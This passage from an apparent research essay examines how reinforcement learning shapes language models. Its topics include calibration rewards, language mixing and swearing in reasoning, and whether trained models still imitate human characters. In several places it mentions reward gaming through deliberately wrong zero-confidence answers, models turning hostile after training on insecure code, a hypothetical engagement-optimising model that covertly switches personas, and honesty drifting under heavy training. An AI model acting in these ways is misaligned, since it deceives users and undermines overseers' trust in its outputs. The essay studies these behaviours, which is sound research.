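Leaderboards have also begun to reward models for not guessing when they are unsure. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A model might know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing on all 40 would give it about 12 more right answers and add 1.2 points to its index score. Guessing would also raise the hallucination rate from zero to 100%. If the index simply subtracts that rate from 100, this would lower the score by 5 points, for a net loss of about 3.8.

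### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward itself. Their model gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

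$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the slope of the average score with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the score is highest when q equals p. If p is 0.3, stating 30% confidence scores 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty scores −0.4, the same as guessing on a test that deducts a point for each mistake.

If a model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone wouldn't ensure this, because the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. If the logarithmic loss from pretraining replaced the Brier score, a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence would get a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's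 best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The researchers tested the reward on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
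|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL, correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary reward.

Ordinary RL lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the trained task from 0.53 to 0.37. The model had probably come to state nearly complete confidence in everything, and its ECE fell only because it was right more often. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain has an ECE of exactly 0.37. The same calculation for the other datasets gives 0.46, which also matches the result.

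The new model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which made its answers longer but was not the main reason for the improvement. Without the analysis, the model's ECE on the trained task was still 0.09, and its answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary RL. Prompting the ordinary RL model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

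Calibrated confidence can improve accuracy. When researchers sampled several answers to a question and gave each a vote, weighting the votes by stated confidence worked better than counting them equally.

Huang and colleagues adjusted the probabilities a model assigns to answers, not the confidence it states. When the model was uncertain, they limited how far preference training could widen the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers. In Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary direct preference optimization, without lowering scores on their reasoning tests.

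These experiments suggest that much of the overconfidence comes from what developers choose to score. But they used models far smaller than Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the correction was weaker on unfamiliar questions. Even with the Brier reward, Damani and colleagues' model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

A similar experiment in mathematics had a less favourable result. The Brier reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding a short stage of SFT on examples of uncertainty analysis reduced ECE further, to 0.08, and gave the best calibration outside mathematics. But it also lowered accuracy outside mathematics to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8% and the 50.9% reached with the Brier reward alone. Damani and colleagues suspect that SFT erased some of the model's knowledge.

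## Why does odd language appear in a model's reasoning?

Damani and colleagues' reward depends on a model's answer and its stated confidence. As in most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward does not depend on the wording of the chain of thought.

That leaves only the KL penalty to keep the wording close to ordinary English, and it is often very weak. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its weight for R1-Zero as 0.001. At that weight, a chain of thought that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model loses about 0.007 points, while a correct answer earns a full point. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow a change in style but did not limit how far the style moved over 10,400 steps.

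### Mixing languages

To stop the mixing of English and Chinese seen in R1-Zero's reasoning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when it trained the finished R1. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If 50 of 1,000 words are in the wrong language, the model gets a reward of 0.95 instead of 1, in addition to its reward for the answer.

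DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as RL went on. Adding it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but programming scores were slightly lower.

Another experiment makes language mixing look more valuable. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese problems to QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and blocked it from writing English words. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on 500 mathematics problems but improved on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination.

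The two experiments are compatible. Li and colleagues stopped a model from using English after it had learned to use it, while DeepSeek trained a model to work without mixing languages. Mixing can be useful to a model that has learned to do it, even if another model could be trained to do nearly as well without it.

Some of the language switches look like sensible shorthand. The English word "undefined" is one token for QwQ, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity". But sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, and it often still failed.

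Li and colleagues attribute the language mixing to RLVR. On the Chinese problems, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers, compared with 8.8% for a Qwen chat model of the same size trained without RLVR. In a smaller model, mixing increased during RL, and rollouts that mixed languages did better than others for the same problem, so training reinforced them.

The DeepSeek models fit this account less well. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, barely more than the 8.4% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The finished R1 mixed them on 27.1%, despite the reward against language mixing. Li and colleagues suspect that always taking the most likely next token in their tests affected this result. Two smaller models trained only to imitate R1's answers, without RL of their own, mixed languages on 21% and 24% of the problems, so SFT can also cause language mixing.

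Saving tokens can't explain every choice of language. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) collected about 7,000 pieces of reasoning from 15 models in 18 languages. The models reasoned mainly in English for most prompts in other languages, but often mainly in Chinese for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts. They may be better at reasoning in English and Chinese because those languages dominate many models' training text.

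Lin and Jurgens also found that switches using the right term were associated with correct answers, while switches that merely sounded natural were associated with wrong ones. In a larger set of more than 80,000 pieces, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. These correlations don't show that switching caused the mistakes, because a model may switch more when a problem is hard.

### English words in strange places

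The o3 string quoted near the start, "disclaim disclaim illusions", is odd in a different way. Every word is English, so DeepSeek's language-consistency reward would give it the maximum score. Repeating a word also uses an extra token, so brevity is an unlikely reason. The string alone isn't enough to explain why the model wrote it. "Disclaim" might have acquired a special use during training, such as marking an idea the model had rejected. It might also be filler that happened to appear in successful rollouts, like the quotation marks in the small mathematics models.

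Published writing may be too strict a standard for a model's reasoning. A commenter on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) points out that people can hide their incoherence in private thoughts, and that babbling nonsense in words is embarrassing. People's private notes would be a fairer comparison.

The rise of "wait" in R1-Zero's reasoning is better documented. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest checking or reconsidering, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and their total rose five- to sevenfold. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning to rethink, but it also doubled the length limit at step 8,200, which could have raised the count simply by allowing longer answers.

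By 2026, some models' reasoning looked like a programmer's hurried notes. While rebuilding a data-recovery tool, Ember-1, the American company Fireworks' version of the Chinese model Kimi K3, wrote "rc71 000?? but ref rc72!!!" followed by "FUCK". The first part means that the model's copy of the program ended with code 71, while the original ended with code 72.

### The swearing study

That example comes from Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026). Vals AI, which tests models, searched for swear words in 200,353 attempts at tasks by 102 models, covering 21 benchmarks. It read the models' reasoning and their messages, but not the commands they ran. Fourteen models swore. The highest rates were:

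| Model | Runs with a swear word |
|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (Xiaomi) | 8.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 4.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash (Xiaomi) | 4.5% |
| Ember-1 (Fireworks) | 1.8% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.5% |

The Belarusian news site Charter 97 reports a total of 635 runs, or about 0.3%, in *ИИ начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026) ("AI has started swearing when solving hard problems"). Xiaomi's two models account for 403 of those runs.

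All 14 models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models didn't swear once in 60,949 runs, though 23 of them produced too little reasoning to draw much of a conclusion. Most of the newer models didn't swear either (44 of 58). There is also an example from before July. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude gave up on a broken coding challenge with "fuck this".

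The most useful comparison is between two generations of one model. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs, while MiMo V2.5 Pro, released in April, swore in none of its 198. The benchmark was the same, so the model must have changed. The newer model may just write more, and may keep going longer when a task goes badly.

Swearing is linked to failure, but the link is easy to overstate. TechSpot reports that 12% of runs with swearing succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs. But the swearing was concentrated in long, difficult tasks, which models often fail with or without it. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an earlier study of that model alone, found the word "fuck" in none of the runs shorter than 100 steps and in 29 of the 370 runs of 500 steps or more. Of the 48 graded runs that contained the word, 46 failed, but so did about 75% of all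 graded runs. Only 4% of the failures contained it, so it would be a poor warning sign. A fairer test would compare runs of similar length on the same benchmark.

Raw counts of swear words can mislead too. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" 316 times, but 241 of these came from two runs in which it got stuck repeating itself. One reply repeated the same few sentences for more than 500,000 characters, about the length of a novel.

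Connor Frank, who wrote both Vals studies, says that models swear "mostly to themselves". Among models other than Inkling 2 Small, 33 graded runs contained "fuck", and the word never appeared in a message. This could happen because reasoning and messages are rewarded differently. When DeepSeek trained R1, it based the helpfulness reward only on the final response, although it based the harmlessness reward on the reasoning as well. If other developers also judge helpfulness and tone from the response alone, training will clean up the messages and leave the reasoning as it is. Vals AI's data can't confirm this because it doesn't include how the models were trained.

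For the same reason, the study can't establish why swearing appeared in mid-2026. Frank told reporters he doesn't fully understand the cause, but suggested that labs now train on harder tasks, where models reach more dead ends. The timing and the long runs are consistent with this, but equally consistent with a few companies having trained on similar reasoning examples that contained swear words.

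### When the working text reaches the user

Many models let users turn off the long chain of thought to get a quick, direct answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those answers are direct in *Beyond Correctness*. They gave 25 models 2,415 questions about images, with thinking on and off, and had another model check the final answers for drafting, which meant self-corrections, half-finished analysis or comments on the process. Short, polished explanations didn't count.

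| Model | Drafting, thinking off | Drafting, thinking on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 66.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.7% | 3.0% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 1.9% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4.5% | 2.1% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 74.9% |

These rates are much higher than a user should expect, because the researchers chose questions that tend to cause such failures. Seed 2.0 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested, so its own low rate is somewhat suspect. There is less reason to doubt the difference between the two modes.

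When thinking is off, the model can only work things out in the answer itself. GPT-5.5 rarely drafted there, and it lost nearly 16 points of accuracy without its chain of thought. Kimi K2.6 drafted in almost half of its answers and lost less than 7. This suggests drafting makes up for some of the missing reasoning, but Seed 2.0 Pro drafted little and lost only about 6 points, so a model can apparently avoid a large loss without it.

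Wang and colleagues then trained two small Qwen models with thinking turned off. One version of the RL based the reward only on whether the answer was correct. The other also deducted 0.05 from a correct answer's reward for drafting, 0.05 for needless repetition, and smaller amounts for contradictions and empty shows of reasoning. Wrong answers got zero in both versions.

| Model | Training | Drafting | Accuracy on ten other tests |
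|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | before RL | 25.8% | 75.8% |
| | correctness only | 33.8% | 77.9% |
| | with deductions | 24.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | before RL | 23.4% | 76.7% |
| | correctness only | 31.5% | 79.6% |
| | with deductions | 17.2% | 78.9% |

Rewarding only correctness made both models draft more. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that RL in non-thinking mode filled a Qwen3 model's answers with "wait" and "let me check".

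Wang and colleagues call the performance loss from the deductions marginal. That is fair for the larger model, which kept about three-quarters of what RL had added on the ten tests, but the smaller model kept less than a tenth. The deductions covered four faults at once, so drafting less may not account for all of the loss. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that this text is always useless.

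### Shorthand, drift or imitation

There is some evidence that drafting in answers and language mixing are useful, but none so far for a string like o3's. A simple test would be to take a model's unfinished reasoning, rewrite the odd parts in plain English with the same meaning, and let the model continue. If accuracy fell, the odd wording may have been helping. Researchers would also need to rewrite ordinary sentences in the same way, because a model might do worse with any text that isn't in its own style.

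If odd wording is only harmless drift, rewriting it should make no difference. Repeating the training with different random seeds should also produce equally capable models with different oddities, much as Clark and colleagues' small model settled on short or long sentences by chance. DeepSeek's language reward mildly supports the drift explanation, since it stopped the model from mixing languages with almost no loss of performance in mathematics. But random drift explains swearing poorly, because models from several companies use the same few words in similar places, often just after a check has failed.

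People do that too, and programmers have posted a lot of such writing online. In one run, Inkling 2 Small even censored itself, writing "F\*CK" 787 times and the full word five times. The asterisk has no use in private notes and can't help with the task, but it is common in text that people write for others. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote that it would stop "pixel-fucking", a joke about fussing over tiny details of a layout. Other human attitudes appear too. Willison (2025) quotes a Gemini model that, in its reasoning, called another model's comments on its code "too smugly accurate to be ChatGPT".

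An AI system can learn to swear without being rewarded for it. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) reports that IBM fed the slang website *Urban Dictionary* to its Watson computer in 2011. Watson began putting "bullshit" in its answers, and IBM had to add a filter.

Imitation doesn't explain the timing, though, because the older models were presumably trained on programmers' complaints too. To find out what changed, one could take MiMo V2.6 Pro's reasoning up to the point where it swears, give the same text to its base model and to V2.5 Pro, and compare the probabilities all three assign to the swear word. If they are similar, the earlier models already had the same tendency, and the newer one just gets into more situations that prompt swearing. If only V2.6 Pro's is high, its post-training raised it, and Xiaomi could search the SFT examples for swearing to see whether the model had copied it or RL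 had made it more common.

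## Is a heavily trained model still imitating people?

The question of where MiMo's swearing comes from applies to chat models in general, and researchers disagree about the answer. Some describe an assistant as a character that the base model learned from human text and that post-training selected and refined. Others describe a heavily trained model as an optimiser, a system that began as a text predictor but that training has since shaped to score well.

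### The assistant as a character

The character account goes back to janus's *Simulators* (2022), a pseudonymous essay about models trained only to predict text. It compares such a model to the laws of physics, which apply to both people and rocks and have no goals. janus calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. Because the same model can write a villain's plan and then the villain's downfall, janus warns against attributing a character's goals to the model.

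Part of this argument depends on the fact that pretraining compares the model's predictions with existing text. It never scores the consequences of anything the model writes, so janus sees no reason for the model to form preferences about those consequences. RL does score what the model writes, so an argument about pure predictors isn't enough to determine what happens to a model after millions of scored rollouts.

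*the void*, a 2025 essay by nostalgebraist, and the discussion beneath it applied the distinction to chat assistants. The language model is the simulator, and the assistant is a character that developers are in effect writing.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turned this into an account of post-training. The three work at Anthropic. They propose that a base model can play many characters, or personas, and that each training example is evidence about which one the assistant is. In its simplest form this is Bayes' rule:

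$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here c is a possible character, x is the prompt and y is the answer that training reinforces. Characters who would likely have given y become more probable.

In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to say there are 38 American states, which was correct in the 1880s. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is a nineteenth-century writer, who would use the old name half the time, and a 99% probability that it is a modern writer, who would use it once in 1,000 times. A single old bird name raises the probability of the nineteenth-century writer to about 83%. The model's answers then reflect that writer's other beliefs too, including the number of states, which the training examples never mentioned.

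A second line of evidence comes from training models to write insecure code. Models trained this way can start expressing a wish to harm people, but this broad change does not appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it implies something different about the person writing it, since someone who adds a security hole on request is only following instructions. The difference in results is hard to explain if training just makes particular outputs more common.

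Researchers have also found evidence inside the models by breaking their internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Marks and colleagues cite work in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. They add that reused features may be easier to find than new ones, which would make this figure too low. The figure also doesn't measure how much the new features matter.

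Assistants also sometimes talk as if they were human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see what reward would have encouraged this.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* objects that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so if a model trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, that would also have looked like a sensible inference about the code's author. A reply says that the training examples were too egregious to pass for ordinary carelessness, and that nobody could have presented old bird names as evidence of a modern writer. The reply is convincing about the birds, and the commenter partly concedes the point. Still, predictions made before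 the experiments would be better evidence for the account.

The account also has a convenient explanation for mistakes that no person would make. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologized for the confusion. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was failing to combine contradictory beliefs about its character, like an actor given inconsistent directions. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and inhuman behaviour is treated as failed imitation, very little can count against it.

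### How much can a reward teach?

The best argument that models are still mostly imitators rests on how much information each kind of training supplies, which Toby Ord compares in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits. Once a model predicts text well, the next token is less surprising, and Ord estimates that it supplies about 3 bits.

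In RL with a right-or-wrong check, the model gets one result for a whole rollout. If it succeeds with probability p, that result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 when p is 1%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a task that takes a million tokens supplies at most a millionth of a bit.

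DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Each check on correctness supplied at most one bit, for a total of at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, at the low end of current practice, would supply 15 trillion bits at Ord's rate of three bits per token, nearly three million times as many. Almost everything such a model knows about chemistry, French or how people argue must have come from its pretraining text.

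Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may learn less than the training offers, though partial credit can supply more than one bit per rollout. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an answer succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely is.

Beren Millidge develops this last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered. Millidge suggests that pretraining supplies a lot of information, most of it unrelated to the task, while every bit from the reward is about succeeding at the task. He admits that this is speculative. The same idea would also explain why RL beats repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers. Fine-tuning uses the same text,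 but most of its signal goes into predicting incidental words.

The few bits from RL can still change a lot. Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long, and choosing tokens at random would produce it once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. If pretraining raises this to one in 1,000 and RL raises it to nine in ten, pretraining has supplied about 156 bits of the improvement and RL about 10. But 10 bits is also enough to raise the frequency of a pet phrase from one answer in 1,000 to nine in ten. The argument from information is therefore strong evidence that a model's knowledge came mostly from human text, but only weak evidence that the model still writes like a person.

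### The model as an optimiser

On the optimiser account, pretraining gave a frontier model useful concepts to start from, and repeated reward then determined what it does with them, so it is misleading to call the model a text predictor with some extra training. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that as the amount of RL grows, the distinction between the language model and its assistant character starts to break down.

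*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that rival theories of what a trained AI would pursue share a justification, which is that under each of them the AI would behave in ways that RL favours. Someone who reasons this way will look at what earned reward before asking what sort of person the model resembles.

RL doesn't need human examples to produce skill. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. A language model starts RL with human habits, so proponents of the optimiser account have to explain how the model could depart from those habits.

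Training can move a model away from human writing in small steps. Suppose a strange style differs from the base model's in five independent ways, each of which appears in one rollout in 100. All five would appear together in one rollout in 10 billion, so at 512 rollouts per step, R1-Zero would have needed about 20 million steps to produce one example. But each change alone would appear about five times per step. If each slightly raises the score, training can make the first one normal, then reinforce the second in rollouts that already have the first, and so on. By the end, the model writes in a way that its base version practically never would, and that perhaps no person ever has. A KL penalty as weak as R1-Zero's would do little to prevent this.

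This argument also has a limit, because every step has to raise the reward, or at least not lower it, and the model must already succeed often enough to learn from the rewards. Millidge thinks RL can master tasks that need relatively few bits of information beyond what the base model knows, but could not teach a model language from scratch. He also notes that developers now often train a base model on examples similar to the tasks that RL will use. This means RL starts closer to the behavior it rewards, and it makes it harder to tell which stage taught the model to behave as it does.

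### What would tell them apart?

If post-training selects a character, rewarding one trait should also produce unrewarded traits that tend to accompany it in people. For example, training a model on outdated bird names also led it to say the US had 38 states. The accompanying traits should change when the prompt gives the model an innocent reason to write the same words.

An optimiser should acquire habits that raise its score or save tokens, whether or not any person has them. It could acquire one of these habits without the traits that accompany it in people. Models from different companies should develop similar habits if their rewards are similar, even when their developers intended different characters.

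Training can also produce habits by accident. The small mathematics models settled on one kind of quotation mark although neither kind affected the score. A habit like that isn't copied from any particular person, but it doesn't help the model score better either. A case for the optimiser account therefore has to show both that no person writes a certain way and that writing that way improves the score.

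ChatGPT began mentioning goblins along with trolls, ogres and other creatures, and the habit spread mostly to its more playful personalities. This is what we would expect if the model were imitating a whimsical character. But the reward for the Nerdy personality also tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins, so a model that was only optimising for reward would have picked up the habit too.

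Dense prose can leave out an optional "that", which saves a token. Clark and colleagues produced this habit with a length penalty alone, which is the clearest success for the optimiser account. But Claude's longer metaphors don't save tokens, and models may have copied the style from machine-written examples.

Both accounts predict the Psych-201 gap, in which post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do in experiments. A model that always plays one competent character will be bad at imitating other people, and so will a model that has learned to give correct answers.

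When a model swears at a program that keeps failing, this looks more like a human habit than a useful one, because people do the same and swearing doesn't help fix the program. The swearing could also have come from a few companies' training examples, in which case the model would be imitating them without selecting a character.

Marks and colleagues describe a behaviour that parallels swearing. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Training is unlikely to have rewarded a habit that goes with worse play.

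None of the four cases was an experiment designed to distinguish between the accounts. The goblin case comes closest, because OpenAI could examine the reward itself, but the reward and the character both favoured the same behaviour. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains the general problem that different motivations can produce very similar behaviour in training but may lead to very different behaviour later. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* calls for evidence from inside models and from interventions, because sampling more of the same behaviour won't distinguish between causes that both produce it.

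Old chatbot text on the web also makes it harder to tell whether a model is imitating people. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots influences the characters that current models play. A new model could pick up a habit that no person has by imitating an older model that acquired it through optimisation.

### Positions in between

One mixed view is that a little RL selects a character and a lot of RL moves the model away from it. Early on, the easiest way for the model to increase its reward is to act more like a careful, helpful person, whom it can already imitate. Once it does that well, further gains have to come from other behavior, which may include things no such person would do. The view is plausible, and it would explain why polite chat models looked like good evidence for the character account while the reasoning of later models looked strange. But R1-Zero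 mixed English and Chinese without ever being trained to play a helpful assistant, so a model doesn't have to go through the two phases in order.

The LessWrong discussion contains another version, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, in which heavy training distorts the existing character without replacing it. A model first learns to be honest. As it then learns to succeed at long tasks, its idea of honesty shifts until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. One participant compares this to how a bat's wing and a whale's flipper evolved from the same ancestral limb, though neither looks much like it.

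Marks and colleagues also consider what they call a router. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch between characters according to how each user responds. Every reply would sound like a recognizable person who wasn't trying to keep the user talking, but the model would switch between these characters in ways that did. Someone would have to compare replies across many users to detect this.

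Their own coin-flip experiment shows that training can also affect what a model writes outside the assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user promised to give it a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message ended just before the result, and Claude continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, the trained model favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

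A pure predictor should have stayed near 50%, because Claude's preference between tasks can't affect a user's coin flip. So the strict version of the character account, in which the trained model still just predicts text about a better-defined assistant, is probably wrong. Marks and colleagues also consider it somewhat too strong. They suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but say the result is also consistent with the model having preferences of its own.

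They expect much larger post-training to create more room for goals that don't belong to any character. But post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they didn't find their account becoming less useful that year. This is their impression, and they offer no measurement.

### Why the point of change is hard to find

To say that a model stopped imitating people at some point in training, researchers would need to measure how much it had changed. The available measures give very different answers. R1's RL stage used about 5% as much computing time as pretraining, while R1-Zero's rewards supplied less than a millionth as many bits of information as pretraining typically does. Measuring how far the weights moved doesn't resolve the question, because a small change in a large model's weights can produce a large change in its behaviour, as Millidge notes.

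KL divergence measures behaviour directly, but averaging it over long texts hides changes that readers notice. Suppose a model chooses between a pet phrase and a plain one once every 1,000 tokens, and training raises the probability of the pet phrase from 1% to 99% but changes nothing else. The divergence there is about 4.5, so the average per token is 0.0045. A second model could reach about the same average if training shifted a 50/50 choice between two words to 55/45 at every token. Readers would soon complain about the pet phrase, but they would probably never notice the second model's change.

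Whether RL seems to have created something new also depends on whether we compare whole proofs or single steps. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row. If the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it completes the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time. This looks like a new ability when we compare whole proofs, but like a more reliable use of the base model's existing moves when we compare single steps.

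Companies rarely release versions from the middle of an RL run, and the training stages overlap. For example, when developers fine-tune a model on another model's successful rollouts, it learns by imitation, but the behavior it copies may have been learned through reward.

A better test would be to save versions of one model throughout a long RL run and track a set of traits that aren't directly rewarded. Researchers would first measure how those traits correlate in human writers. If training selects a character, the traits should rise and fall together in the model roughly as they do in people. If heavy training departs from the character, that pattern should weaken as the run goes on, perhaps much earlier for sentence structure than for manners. Repeating the run with different random seeds would help rule out chance results. Researchers could try this on an open model such as Olmo 3, but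 a null result there would be weak evidence about frontier models with far longer RL runs.

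## Can a model keep the ability and lose the habits?

Developers can try to remove a habit without knowing whether the model still imitates people. They can change the rewards, the training examples, the instructions it gets when people use it, or its internal activity as it writes. Each of these has changed how at least one model writes, but only some of the experiments tested whether the model stayed as capable.

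### Rewards

The goblins came from a reward that had nothing to do with difficult tasks, so OpenAI could simply drop it. More often a developer has to add a reward, as Damani and colleagues did for calibration at a cost of about one point of accuracy. A reward for readable prose could look like this:

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y) + \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s scores readability from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on readability. With λ at 0.1, an unreadable right answer gets a reward of 1 and a perfectly readable wrong one gets 0.1, so giving up correctness for readability always lowers the reward.

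The model can still lose some accuracy if writing plainly makes mistakes more likely. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a plain style raises s from 0 to 1 but lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 85%. The average reward rises from 0.90 to 0.95, so training favours the plain style. But the model that maximises this reward never gives up more accuracy than λ, which is ten percentage points at 0.1 and one at 0.01. A small λ could still have a large effect, because when nearly all the rollouts for a prompt are right, readability is the main difference between them, as length was in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

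Measuring readability is the hard part, because a judge model can follow prose that a person can't. That is close to what Kernion thinks went wrong with Claude. The new reward can also reinforce traits nobody intended, as happened with OpenAI's Nerdy reward, which was itself an attempt to improve ChatGPT's style.

### Training examples

Sometimes a developer can keep the training but change what it implies about the model's character. For example, prompts that openly asked for insecure code prevented the wider change in character that training on such code had caused. Anthropic found that asking for cheating during training worked the same way.

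The same trick might work for dense prose. If a training prompt stated that the reader was another model, the model might use the terse style only in that setting. That is far from certain, since the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

For sameness, there is a more thorough remedy. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start from the idea that SFT teaches two things at once: how to write a good answer, and what answers tend to be about. Developers want the first. The second comes from a narrow set of examples and replaces the variety of the web. The researchers want the trained model to follow

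$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q^{*}(y \mid x, z)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is a short description of its content. R, the choice of content, should come from pretraining, and Q\*, the way of writing it up, should come from SFT.

A Qwen model tagged each passage of the pretraining text with its topic, location, characters and so on. The new model learned to write the tags and then the passage. In SFT, the example answers also had tags, but the loss excluded them, so the model learned to write answers that fit the tags without learning which tags were most common in the examples. When answering a prompt, the model writes some tags and then an answer that fits them.

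When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", a model trained with ordinary SFT wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. The annotated model responded to the same prompt by first writing tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, then a story about a young woman drawn to a shadow.

A judge model labelled many such stories by genre, location and six other attributes. The scores below are the average entropy of those labels, which is higher when the stories are more varied:

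| Model size (parameters) | Base | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Springer and colleagues highlight the 85%, which is the best of the three.

Annotation probably reduces ability slightly. On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest annotated model averaged 62.3% and the ordinary one 62.4%. The annotated model scored lower on seven of the nine, but an eight-point lead on BoolQ brought its average nearly level. Without BoolQ, the averages are 61.8% and 63.1%. The annotated model may have done worse because the tags replaced some of the pretraining text, so it was trained on less text for the same compute. On grade-school mathematics, it scored a point higher.

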